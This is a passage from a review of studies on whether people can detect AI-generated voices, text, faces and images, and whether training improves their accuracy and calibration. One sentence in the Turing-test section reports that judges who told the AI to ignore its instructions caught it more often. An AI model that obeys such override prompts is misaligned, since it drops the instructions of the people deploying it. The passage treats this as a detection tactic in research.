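| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 67.4% | 39.2% | 0.73 | +0.09 |
| Ivory and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones, cleaned | 56.5% | 48.6% | 0.20 | +0.07 |
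| Lavan and colleagues | The same cleaned clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | +0.29 |

(For the first three rows, d′ and c follow from the pooled percentages.)

Participants in Ivory and colleagues' study heard the same voice clones as those in Lavan and colleagues' study but were much less inclined to answer "real". They had studied labelled fakes beforehand, which may have made them more suspicious.

People also seem to judge each voice partly against the others they have just heard, and to doubt real voices when the fakes are good. Lavan and colleagues' listeners called the same real recordings human 81% of the time when the AI voices were generic, but only 62% when the AI voices were cloned.

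Müller and Choong's players were worse at telling real speech from fake than players of a 2021 version of the game, and slightly more suspicious. Müller and Choong found that accuracy on fakes had barely changed (72.9% then, 71.2% now), while accuracy on real speech had fallen from 72.7% to 64.1%. These percentages give a fall in d′ from about 1.21 to 0.92 and a small shift in c from 0 to −0.10. The fall in d′ complicates their main conclusion, which they infer from the same comparison, that people are no worse at hearing flaws but have become more distrustful of real speech.

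Better fakes could explain both changes without any general loss of trust. The newer game included commercial systems whose voices players detected only 61.3% of the time, and it drew some of its real recordings from collections that did not exist in 2021. Its players had also chosen to play a game about spotting fakes. To find out whether people trust recorded speech less than they used to, researchers would need to play the same recordings to comparable groups several years apart.

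## AI-written text

In two experiments on poems that preceded the best-known deepfake experiment, readers were overconfident when they rated their own ability but not when they could earn money for an accurate estimate. Payment may not explain the difference, because the poems also changed between the two experiments, and the second set was easier to tell apart. In other research, teachers judging essays were right about half the time but felt about 80% sure, while a few people who regularly write with chatbots were right about 91% of the time.

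### Poems and the paid estimate

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, showed readers ten pairs of poems. In each pair, a person had written one poem and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had written the other from the same opening lines. Readers had to pick out the human poem, and could earn €0.50 if they got a randomly drawn pair right. The two experiments differed in several ways:

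| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human poems | By amateurs recruited online | By professionals such as Maya Angelou |
| GPT-2 poems | Hand-picked | Hand-picked for some readers, random for others |
| Confidence question | "How confident are you?" (0 to 100) | "How many of the ten did you get right?" |
| When | Before the test | After the test |
| Pay for a correct estimate | None | €0.50 |
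| Average answer | 62.3 | 5.99 of 10 (59.9%) |
| Accuracy | 50.2% | 59.4% |

In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 readers gave a rating higher than their score. In the second, 72 of 185 overestimated their score, and the average estimate was almost exactly right. Köbis and Mossink conclude that financial rewards can curb overconfidence, but acknowledge that the poems also differed in quality.

How the poems were chosen matters more than the payment. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by about 11.6 points, mostly because accuracy rose by 9.2 points, while average confidence fell by only 2.4. Accuracy rose mainly because some readers saw GPT-2 poems that nobody had hand-picked. Those readers were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for readers of the hand-picked poems. If both groups guessed that they had six out of ten right, the first underestimated its accuracy by about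 six points and the second overestimated its accuracy by about as much.

Köbis and Mossink also found that estimated and actual scores were related, with a slope of 0.93. But the published statistics are consistent only with a regression line forced through zero. Such a line would have a slope of 0.91 even if guesses and scores were unrelated, because both averaged about six. The slope therefore doesn't show that readers who guessed one point higher scored almost one point higher. The same statistics imply a correlation of only about 0.26, so readers had a vague idea of how well they had done.

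A rating of 62 on a scale from "not at all" to "very" confident can't be compared with accuracy because it isn't a predicted score. Asking people to predict their score solves that problem, but a good match on one test may be luck, since people tend to guess a little over half. A convincing test of calibration would ask the same question about an easy set and a hard set, to see whether the estimates change. To measure the effect of payment, researchers would have to keep the poems and the question the same and pay only some readers. In Köbis and colleagues' video experiment, the paid guess was still about four points too high.

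### Why readers agreed on the wrong answers

Readers of short texts often make the same mistakes as one another. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 people on self-descriptions like those in Airbnb, freelancer and dating profiles. Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on real profiles wrote the synthetic ones. Accuracy in the three main experiments was 50% to 52%, and neither a bonus for high scores nor feedback after every answer improved it. Frank and colleagues found almost equally low accuracy with news articles from GPT-3.

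If everyone had guessed at random, readers would have agreed with each other only by chance. They agreed slightly more than that, so they must have shared some cues. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made readers suspicious with the features that actually marked AI text:

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
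| Repetition | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical mistakes | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |

Readers correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing but gave them too little weight. They misread three other cues, taking signs of human writing for signs of AI or the reverse. They also took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, although AI wrote about as many of these profiles as people did. A rule that flagged a profile as AI-written if at least one in three raters had called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, seven percentage points more often than the readers.

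Jakesch and colleagues then used a model of these habits to choose AI profiles that readers would like. Readers judged 65.7% of the chosen profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the real ones. That gives a d′ of about −0.36, close to the figure for StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers produced this hyperrealism deliberately by filtering the profiles, whereas with the faces it was a by-product of the generator.

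The experiment provides little evidence about confidence, because readers gave their verdict and their certainty on one five-point scale, from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". The particular cues are also out of date, because GPT-2 and the small version of GPT-3 often wrote nonsense, which later models rarely do. The lasting finding is that people have firm, widely shared ideas about how machines write, and these ideas can be wrong.

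### Teachers and essays

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested 89 trainee teachers at a German university and 200 experienced teachers, most of them in the UK and North America. Each teacher judged whether four English essays were written by a student or by ChatGPT. Two were by secondary school students learning English, one weak and one strong. The other two were by ChatGPT, which the researchers had given the official scoring descriptions for both levels. Teachers rated their confidence in each judgment on a six-step scale from 50% ("I guessed") to 100% ("very sure").

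| Essay | Trainees right | Trainees' confidence | Experienced teachers right | Experienced teachers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 53.7% | 78% | 83.0% | 81% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 40.2% | 78% | 11.0% | 83% |
| Strong, by a student | 53.7% | 76% | 63.0% | 79% |
| Strong, by ChatGPT | 50.0% | 77% | 64.5% | 78% |

(The confidence figures for each kind of essay follow from the published regression and the shares of each verdict.)

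The trainees did no better than guessing and were about 28 points too confident. The experienced teachers got 55% right and were about 25 points too confident. Some of this overconfidence may come from the confidence scale, which starts at 50%, like the slider in the video experiments. But the scale can't explain why the experienced teachers were most confident about the essay that nearly all of them misjudged.

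Participants reasonably assumed that weak essays came from students, and they attributed 86% of the weak essays to students. As a result, they tended to be right about the weak student essays and wrong about the weak ChatGPT essay. Their confidence averaged about 79% when they were right and 81% when they were wrong, so it didn't indicate which judgments were mistaken. They had some ability to tell strong student essays from strong ChatGPT essays (d′ = 0.70).

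Every teacher saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so the 11% is based on a single piece of writing. The experienced teachers also differed from the trainees in more than experience, since they were native English speakers and the researchers told them only that some essays were AI-generated, whereas the trainees knew that half were. That may be why experienced teachers answered "student" two thirds of the time.

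Other researchers also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Pure Poet*, by Gunser, Gottschling and colleagues, readers recognised 58% of AI-written literary texts and 60% of human ones, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Fleckenstein and colleagues took their scale from this study. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment in which people tried to identify the chatbot's essay in each pair. Those who thought they could spot it did no better than those who were less sure.

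### People who write with chatbots

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who were much better at spotting AI text. They hired freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under a thousand words. Half came from American publications such as the New York Times, and half were written by AI with the same headlines. For each article, readers judged whether a person or AI wrote it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their judgment in a paragraph. They got no feedback.

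Four people who never used chatbots, or never used them for writing, caught 56.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 51.7% of the human ones. A fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well. These five "experts" went on to judge four more sets of 60 articles:

| AI articles written by | Caught | Human articles called AI | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
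|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 94.7% | 4.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 92.0% | 4.38 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 95.3% | 4.48 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 88.0% | 4.21 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the usual signs | 74.0% | 7.3% | 83.3% | Lower still |

(The first three columns of figures are averages over the five experts.)

The experts were most confident on the set they judged most accurately and less confident on the sets they found hard. In the last set, 15% of their confidence ratings were 1, the lowest possible. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did for most viewers of pictures and videos, although five averages can't show whether each expert was less confident about the articles they misjudged.

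The non-experts' average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, close to the experts' 4.39, although their accuracy was 42 percentage points lower. If a rating of 1 means 0% sure, the non-experts were 76% sure and the experts 85%; if it means 50%, they were 88% and 92% sure. Either way, the non-experts were at least 23 points too confident and the experts were slightly underconfident.

One expert caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only five of 30 when the generator changed to o1-pro, and none in the set after that. The expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Nobody told the expert about the errors, so nothing prompted a change of method. The majority vote of all five experts didn't reveal the problem, because it was wrong about only one of the 300 articles.

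### Newer models and live conversations

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, traced the same kind of failure in a much larger group. They showed 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Each person made a single choice, and the instructions asked half of them to find the AI's answer and half to find the human's. Sensitivity was 1.36 and 1.10 on these two tasks with GPT-4, but 0.77 and 0.27 with GPT-5. (These values come from choices between pairs, so they aren't comparable with the d′ values for single items.)

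GPT-4's answers had been longer than people's, and judges had correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still relied on length. They made little use of the better clues, which were dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when given the same pairs, so the pairs did contain usable information.

Judges also rated their confidence from 1 to 100, but the main results don't use those ratings. The nearly 4,000 ratings could show whether the most confident judges were right more often, and whether confidence fell when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4. One rating per person is too few to measure an individual's insight into their own accuracy.

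In a Turing test, judges can ask questions. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 126 students and 158 people from Prolific take turns as judges in 1,023 games. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human and said how sure they were. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, judges chose it as the human in 73% of its games, so they identified the real person only 27% of the time, worse than chance. They chose GPT-4.5 in 36% of games without those instructions, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, in 23%.

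Jones and Bergen plot the judges' confidence for every game and print four example games. The judges in all four were wrong but 80% to 87% sure, including one who had remarked that it was hard to guess this time. Four selected examples don't show how confident the other judges were, but judges who are right 27% of the time will be overconfident unless their confidence is also unusually low.

At the end of the study, participants estimated their own accuracy. Students who gave higher estimates were more accurate, but there was no such link among participants from Prolific. Judges may have found their accuracy hard to estimate because most of them made small talk, which the AI could do well. Judges who typed something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its instructions were right most often, but few did either.

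### What experience changes

These experiments suggest that ordinary chatbot use teaches people little about detecting AI-written text. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found no benefit from chatbot use when the AI answers came from GPT-4. When they came from GPT-5, frequent users did better if asked to find the AI's answer, but not if asked to find the human's.

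Russell and colleagues' experts had a more specific kind of experience, because they used chatbots to write and edit. Someone who rewrites AI prose for a living repeatedly sees the same phrases and sentence patterns and knows which text came from the machine, whereas people who judge essays or chat with strangers rarely find out. This would explain the experts' skill, but five people are too few to establish it. They may have been careful readers who were drawn to editing work. Having to explain their judgments in writing can't be the reason, since the non-experts had to do that too.

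Confidence changed much less than accuracy. Experienced teachers were a few points more confident than trainees, and experts were a third of a point more confident than non-experts. So the experts were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy had risen to match the confidence that most people already have. Experience with student essays raised confidence about as much as expertise did, but raised accuracy by only six points.

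### Confident false accusations

A teacher who mistakes a student's essay for ChatGPT's may accuse the student of cheating. Experienced teachers called 37% of the strong student essays AI-generated, compared with 17% of the weak ones, so good writers were at greater risk. According to UC San Diego, teachers there also did worse when a pair of essays included a particularly well-written one by a student.

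Half the essays in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiment were synthetic. In a class where few students cheat, most accusations made by someone as accurate as the experienced teachers would be false. Suppose ChatGPT wrote ten of 100 strong essays. That person would catch about six of them and accuse 33 of the 90 honest students, so five out of six accusations would be wrong. Someone as accurate as the experts were on GPT-4o's articles would catch nine and accuse three honest students, so one accusation in four would still be wrong.

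When experienced teachers judged an essay to be AI-written, they were about 76% sure on average, whether ChatGPT or a student had written it. For strong essays, they were slightly surer of false accusations (78%) than of correct ones (76%). Acting only on confident accusations would therefore not have made them more reliable.

A panel is safer than one confident reader. Russell and colleagues' five experts, voting together, flagged none of the 150 human-written articles as AI-generated, although one of them had wrongly flagged nine of 30 in a single set. With no errors in 150 articles, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, and professional journalism may be easier to recognize as human-written than student essays. Few schools could hire such a panel. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding oral examinations to written assignments so that a teacher can check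 whether students understand what they handed in.

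## Training people to spot AI-generated faces

The people best at spotting AI-written text had worked with it regularly, knowing which passages a machine had written. Several research teams have tried to give people similar experience with faces in sessions of five minutes to about an hour. Lists of typical flaws made people more likely to call a face fake, but only a little better at telling synthetic faces from real ones. Practice at judging a face as a whole helped much more, though so far only with faces from StyleGAN generators. In the two experiments with published confidence ratings, trained people were about as overconfident as untrained people.

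### Lists of typical flaws

Nightingale and Farid (2022) trained 219 people to spot synthetic faces by showing them examples of flaws and telling them the right answer after every face. The trained participants scored 59.0%, against 48.2% for untrained participants. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, object that Nightingale and Farid did not assign people to the two groups at random, and that the trained group received both the examples and the feedback. Nightingale and Farid had also removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws, so it is unclear how often the flaws in the tutorial appeared in the test.

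Bray and colleagues randomly assigned 280 people, most of them young Europeans, to four groups:

- The control group ranked greeting messages, to fill the time that the others spent on training.
- The familiarisation group looked at 20 faces that they knew were synthetic.
- The one-time advice group read about ten telltale flaws, such as mismatched earrings, strange clothing fabric and distorted text in the background, with two example pictures of each.
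- The last group read the same advice and also saw a reminder of the ten flaws under every test picture.

Everyone then judged 20 pictures, drawn at random from 50 StyleGAN2 faces and 50 photographs. Bray and colleagues did not discard bad synthetic faces, which should have favoured people who knew what flaws to look for. They did not tell participants how many of the pictures were fake, and they paid a bonus to the top half. People took 78 seconds per picture on average, so haste can't explain their mistakes.

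| Group | Synthetic faces caught | Real faces called synthetic | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.8% | 31.6% | 59.7% | 0.52 | +0.22 |
| Familiarisation | 62.0% | 40.4% | 60.5% | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| One-time advice | 62.3% | 34.2% | 64.2% | 0.72 | +0.05 |
| Advice with reminders | 69.1% | 39.5% | 64.3% | 0.76 | −0.12 |

(Here d′ and c follow from the pooled percentages.)

Familiarisation made people more suspicious but changed little else. People who had looked at 20 fakes correctly identified 10 percentage points more of the synthetic faces than the control group, but also mistook 9 points more of the real faces for fakes. Advice also made people more suspicious, and d′, a measure of how well people tell real faces from synthetic ones, was about 0.2 higher in both advice groups.

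Bray and colleagues conclude that these simple interventions do not help. They calculated d′ for each participant and found no reliable difference between the four groups, although their test statistic gives a p-value of about .06, which is close to significance. Pooled together, the two advice groups were 4.5 points more accurate than the control group, with a confidence interval from about half a point to almost nine points. Bray and colleagues designed the experiment to detect only moderate effects, and they argue that a gain of about two points would be of little use to policymakers. The advice probably improved accuracy slightly.

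The training looks much more effective when judged by the share of fakes caught. Gray and colleagues describe the control group as 51% accurate and the trained groups as around 60% accurate, but 51% is roughly the share of synthetic faces that the control group caught. Its accuracy on all the pictures was almost 60%.

The advice helped so little partly because only some of the ten flaws were useful. When people cited mismatched earrings as their reason for calling a face synthetic, they were right about eight times for every mistake. Strange fabric and mismatched glasses were also good signs. But the sign people used most often, accessories that don't make sense, misled them almost as often as it helped. Advised participants relied on the four most dependable signs in only about 27% of their answers, probably because many synthetic faces have no earrings or glasses to check.

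### Five minutes of practice with feedback

Gray and colleagues' experiments with super-recognisers also included a training programme, which combined practice with a list of flaws to look for. Participants saw six synthetic faces, each with a note on what was wrong with it, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten faces, learning after each one whether they had been right, and looked at the six flawed faces again. The training took about five minutes. Gray and colleagues did not ask about confidence or retest anyone later.

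The test used faces from StyleGAN3, the successor of StyleGAN2. Each row of the table describes a different set of people:

| Group | Training | Synthetic faces caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical viewers | None | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Typical viewers | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers | None | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

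Both sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) changed with training. The averages imply that trained super-recognisers caught far more fakes without rejecting more real faces, which is a gain in skill. Typical viewers improved only from below chance to about chance. Someone who stopped trusting a misleading first impression and answered at random would show the same change. After training, typical viewers no longer found the synthetic faces more convincing than the real ones, but they still could not tell the two apart.

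In a second experiment, participants saw a real face and a synthetic face side by side and picked the synthetic one. Being more suspicious of every face can't raise scores on this test, because one of the two is always fake. Trained people still did better than untrained people, though by less than in the first experiment. Super-recognisers' accuracy was 64% with training and 54% without, and typical viewers' was 48% and 42%. The gains in the first experiment were therefore not due only to greater suspicion.

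It is less clear whether the improvement came from knowing the flaws. The untrained groups did no alternative task, and trained people took almost twice as long over each face (among typical viewers, about 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without). Trained typical viewers who took longer also tended to have a higher d′ (r = 0.32), so the training may have worked partly by persuading people to look more carefully.

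Gray and colleagues expect this kind of training, which depends on visible flaws, to lose its value as generators improve. They point to earlier work on morphs, which blend photographs of two people so that both can use one passport. Training helped people spot morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. When researchers removed those flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as unusually smooth skin, training made no difference.

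### Seeing real faces as well as fakes

Chen, Seo and colleagues, in *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025), compared three kinds of training and measured participants' confidence. They gave 237 American adults two training sessions each. One group studied flaws in accessories, skin and backgrounds. A second group pressed one button to see three real faces and another to see a ready-made synthetic face of the same race and gender, which was meant to show how a generator learns from photographs. The third group did both exercises.

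Before training, after one session and after two, participants judged a new set of 16 real and 16 synthetic faces. Half the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from StyleGAN3. After each face, participants rated their confidence on a slider from 50% ("by chance") to 100% ("fully confident"). Results for the three groups together were:

| | Before training | After one session | After two sessions |
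|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic faces recognised | 52.0% | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| Real faces recognised | 64.0% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Accuracy | 58.0% | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| d′ | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| c | +0.15 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Confidence about synthetic faces | 77.1% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| Confidence about real faces | 80.4% | 79.6% | 80.1% |

(Here too, d′ and c follow from the pooled percentages.)

People became better at telling real faces from synthetic ones, and they switched from leaning toward "real" to leaning toward "synthetic". The switch matters on websites where most faces are real. If 50 of 1,000 profile pictures were synthetic, these participants would have caught 26 of them before training and wrongly judged 342 real faces to be synthetic. After two sessions, they would have caught 35 and misjudged 410 real faces.

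Accuracy fell by about two points after the second session. The fall was largest in the group that studied only flaws, whose accuracy on real faces dropped from 59% to 54%. Within that group, the drop was steepest among participants who had scored above the median before training. They recognised 76% of the real faces at first and 54% after two sessions. Some of that drop was bound to happen, because people who score high on one test have usually had some luck. But luck had helped the above-median participants in the other two groups just as much, and they still recognised about 70% or more.

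Chen and colleagues suggest that the flaws-only group became too suspicious because it saw only synthetic faces during training, while the other two groups also saw real ones. Bray and colleagues' familiarisation group also saw only fakes and became more suspicious. People who have studied only fakes know which oddities synthetic faces can have, but not how often real photographs contain a strange earring or a blurred background.

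Chen and colleagues had no untrained control group, so the first session's gain could in principle be due to practice. Participants got no feedback during the tests, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Learning how synthetic faces look overall

In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Dawel says that better generators already limit how much learning about flaws can help people. Two teams therefore focused on the general impressions, such as good proportions, that had misled participants in the hyperrealism experiment.

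At the University of Southampton, Seabrooke, Pattni and Higham (2024), in *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, tested a programme called DISCERN-AI on StyleGAN2 faces. It combines explicit instruction with practice. Participants see a mixture of real and synthetic faces, guess which is which and learn the right answer, and each block of practice deals with a single feature. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), the programme takes 15 to 20 minutes and has three parts:

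1. People learn to reverse the cues that mislead them. Well-proportioned and familiar faces are more likely to be synthetic, and memorable ones are more likely to be real.
2. They learn to use helpful cues that they tend to overlook. Very polished pictures are more likely to be synthetic, and quirky ones are more likely to be real.
3. They learn to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which are no help with these faces.

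Seabrooke and colleagues ran four experiments with 661 people, some of whom did a control task instead of the training. Before training, and in the control groups, people did worse than chance. After training they did better than chance, and a shortened version of the programme still had this effect 20 days later. Seabrooke says in the university's release that trained people caught more synthetic faces and raised fewer false alarms. If so, d′ must have risen. Neither the release nor the abstract gives d′, c or any measure of confidence, so the size of the gain is unclear, and trained people may have been only a few points above chance.

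Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, left out the instruction. They trained 45 people at the Australian National University without ever explaining how synthetic faces differ from real ones. Dawel, Mah and colleagues, in *People can learn to spot AI faces*, an article for general readers, describe the procedure:

1. Participants took a test. In one version they saw three StyleGAN3-era faces at a time, two real and one synthetic, and picked the synthetic one.
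2. They then looked at about 100 other faces, knowing whether each was real or synthetic.
3. They rated every one of these faces on six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. They had to work out for themselves how each quality was related to the labels.
4. They took the test again with faces that had not appeared in the training.

Synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical and less expressive than real ones, in addition to the differences that DISCERN-AI teaches. With training, average accuracy on the three-face test rose from 40%, slightly above the 33% expected from guessing, to 80%. If people picked whichever face looked most artificial, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.2 before training and 1.7 afterwards. All 45 participants improved, and several came close to 100%.

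The increase in d′ is at least twice the largest increase from training on flaws, which was 0.7 for Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers. As in Gray and colleagues' side-by-side test, a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" could not have affected the score. The test therefore doesn't measure this tendency (c), and it can't show whether training would also make people more suspicious of faces they see one at a time.

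Dawel and colleagues ran a test–retest control study and found that practice from taking the test twice did not account for the gain. A team at the University of Victoria in Canada then repeated the training online. MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, quotes Mah as saying that the Canadians improved just as much, and Tanaka as putting the improvement at nearly 30 per cent in under an hour. That is less than the doubling in Australia, so the two figures may come from different tests.

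The control study doesn't show which part of the training worked. Participants saw far more faces than Bray and colleagues' familiarisation group did, saw real faces as well as synthetic ones, and had to judge six qualities of each. Looking at 100 labelled faces might have been enough without the ratings. A researcher could test this by having another group rate the same labelled faces on something irrelevant, such as how old the person looks. If that group improved just as much, the six qualities would be useful for keeping people's attention on the faces but would not be the source of the skill.

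### Faces from other generators

Dawel and colleagues trained and tested people only on faces from StyleGAN3, and they acknowledge that the telltale qualities may differ for other models. They also don't know how long the gain lasts, or whether the training works for children and older adults. DISCERN-AI has a 20-day follow-up but covers only StyleGAN2.

Skill transfers partly between these two related generators. Chen and colleagues trained people only on StyleGAN3 faces, and their published averages imply that the share of StyleGAN2 faces people recognised as synthetic rose from about 36% to 57%. Part of that increase came from people becoming more inclined to call any face synthetic, since the share of real faces they mistook for synthetic ones also rose by about seven percentage points.

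Transfer to diffusion models is more doubtful, and some evidence suggests the lessons could mislead. Ivory and colleagues tested faces from Adobe Firefly and asked participants how much each face would stand out in a crowd. On average, participants rated the synthetic faces as standing out slightly more than the real ones (3.18 against 3.05 on a five-point scale), whereas StyleGAN2 faces had stood out less than real ones. People trained to treat distinctive faces as usually real would therefore have been slightly misled by that rule when judging the Firefly faces.

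DISCERN-AI teaches people to ignore smooth skin, which is sound advice for StyleGAN2 faces. But in Ivory and colleagues' study, participants who said they had relied on smooth skin were more accurate than the others, and it was the only one of the eight cues they rated that was linked with accuracy. The set contained just 20 Firefly faces, so neither result should become a new rule. The results show that a useless cue can become useful, or a cue can reverse, when the generator changes.

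McGuire and colleagues also tried training, in an experiment that included both StyleGAN2 and Firefly faces. Ivory and colleagues, who give no d′, c or confidence figures for the study, report that training made people more sceptical about whether faces were real but no more accurate at classifying them. Bray and colleagues' familiarisation group showed the same pattern.

### Did confidence rise faster than skill?

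Bray and colleagues asked for confidence after every picture, on a nine-point scale from "no confidence at all" to "complete confidence". Mean confidence was 6.77 in the control group, 6.47 after familiarisation, 7.18 after one-time advice and 6.80 with reminders. If the bottom of the scale means 0% and the top 100%, one-time advice raised confidence by about five points and accuracy by 4.5. With reminders, accuracy rose by about the same amount but confidence barely changed. Overall, then, training did not raise confidence much more than accuracy.

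The averages don't show that one-time advice mostly raised people's confidence in their "synthetic" answers. The control group was much surer of its "real" answers (7.15) than of its "synthetic" ones (5.92), as viewers of deepfake videos had been in Köbis and colleagues' experiment. After the advice, the two ratings were almost equal, at 7.18 and 6.99. But "synthetic" answers were hardly more reliable: if half the pictures were fake, about 62% of them would be right in the control group and 65% after the advice. "Real" answers improved a little more, from 59% right to 64%, yet people were no surer of them. Perhaps a list of flaws makes people surer when they reject a face because it gives them something definite to point to.

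Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Bray and colleagues measured this with the gamma correlation, which compares each person's right answers with their wrong ones. It is 0 if the right answers were rated higher no more often than the wrong ones, and 1 if they always were. The averages were:

| Group | Average gamma | Right answer had the higher rating |
|---|---|---|
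| Control | 0.06 | 53% of pairs |
| Familiarisation | 0.13 | 57% of pairs |
| One-time advice | 0.21 | 61% of pairs |
| Advice with reminders | 0.14 | 57% of pairs |

(The last column leaves out pairs with equal ratings.)

The results do not establish that training improved insight, even though the control group's figure was not reliably different from zero and the other three groups' figures were. The four figures are close together compared with the spread between people, and only the one-time advice group differs noticeably from the control group. A slight improvement would also be expected from the higher d′ alone.

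Confident people were also no more accurate than others. The correlation between a person's average confidence and accuracy was 0.04 in the control group, −0.02 after familiarisation and 0.02 with reminders. For one-time advice, the preprint gives −0.51 with a p-value above .7. These can't both be right, because a correlation that large among 82 people would have a p-value far below .001. The correlation is probably the misprint, since Bray and colleagues describe none of the four as significant.

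In Chen and colleagues' experiment, average confidence rose from 79% to 83% over the two sessions while accuracy rose from 58% to 63%, so the gap was about 20 points at the start and the end. It narrowed to 17 points after the first session, because accuracy rose faster than confidence, then widened after the second, when accuracy fell but confidence did not. Part of the gap may come from the slider's starting point, but that can't explain the changes.

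The training had a larger effect on which kind of face people were overconfident about. On synthetic faces, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 25 points to 16. On real faces it grew from 16 to 23, because people judged more of them to be fake and felt just as sure as before. The training therefore made people less likely to be overconfident when trusting a fake profile, but more likely to be overconfident when dismissing a real person.

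Dawel and colleagues report that confidence was appropriately calibrated only after the training they tested, and that people became surer of their correct answers. The published summaries give no confidence ratings, so it is unclear whether average confidence matched accuracy or people only became better at sensing which answers were right. That improvement in sensing would follow almost automatically from the higher scores. As with the expert readers of AI text, accuracy may also have risen to match confidence that had hardly changed.

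Any match between people's confidence and their accuracy would last only as long as the faces resembled those in the training. Averaged over Chen and colleagues' three tests, participants recognised 78% of the StyleGAN3 faces as AI-generated and were 86% sure of their answers. They recognised only 51% of the StyleGAN2 faces, which had fewer visible flaws, but were still 80% sure.

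## A lesson for intelligence analysts and feedback on videos

The face training described above often made people more likely to call real faces fake. Two experiments from 2026 used more varied material. In one, a half-hour lesson helped American intelligence analysts recognise more AI-generated pictures without making them doubt more photographs. In the other, people who learned the right answer after every video did better when they judged the same videos again, but they may have remembered some of the answers. Neither experiment shows whether people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely afterwards. An earlier experiment on AI-written text gives better evidence of how feedback affects confidence.

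### What the analysts learned

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested 32 analysts who worked for the US government in 2024. An expert taught them remotely, using slides that showed 50 AI-generated pictures and seven photographs. The AI pictures came from three diffusion models: Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The lesson covered five kinds of flaw:

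- impossible anatomy, such as wrong hands or teeth
- an artificial style, such as plastic-looking skin
- objects that couldn't work, and garbled writing
- inconsistent shadows, reflections or perspective
- scenes that make no cultural or historical sense

The seven photographs had oddities too, such as compression marks and uneven focus, to teach analysts that an oddity doesn't prove a picture is AI-generated. The expert also warned them not to rely too much on any single clue.

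Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 others after it, taking 27 seconds per picture on average. All the pictures showed people, alone or in groups, and about half were AI-generated. The researchers divided the pictures into sets A and B. One group saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. Comparing the two groups on the same set therefore shows what changed after the lesson, even if one set was harder.

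This design does not separate the effect of the lesson from that of practice, because everyone had already judged 40 pictures by the second test. Separating them would require a third group that took both tests with no lesson in between. But practice without feedback probably helps little.

### Nine points, or five and a half?

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%. They attribute this mostly to real photographs, which analysts recognised 14.2 points more often. The gain on AI pictures was 4 points and could have been due to chance. If they are right, the lesson mainly made analysts less likely to mistake real photographs for fakes, whereas most face training mainly helps people catch fakes.

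However, each of these figures is the difference between the two groups' improvements, not the effect of the lesson. The group that started with set B improved by 10 points and the group that started with set A improved by 1, which gives the reported 9. If the lesson helped both groups equally and the sets were equally hard, the difference would be zero, however effective the lesson was.

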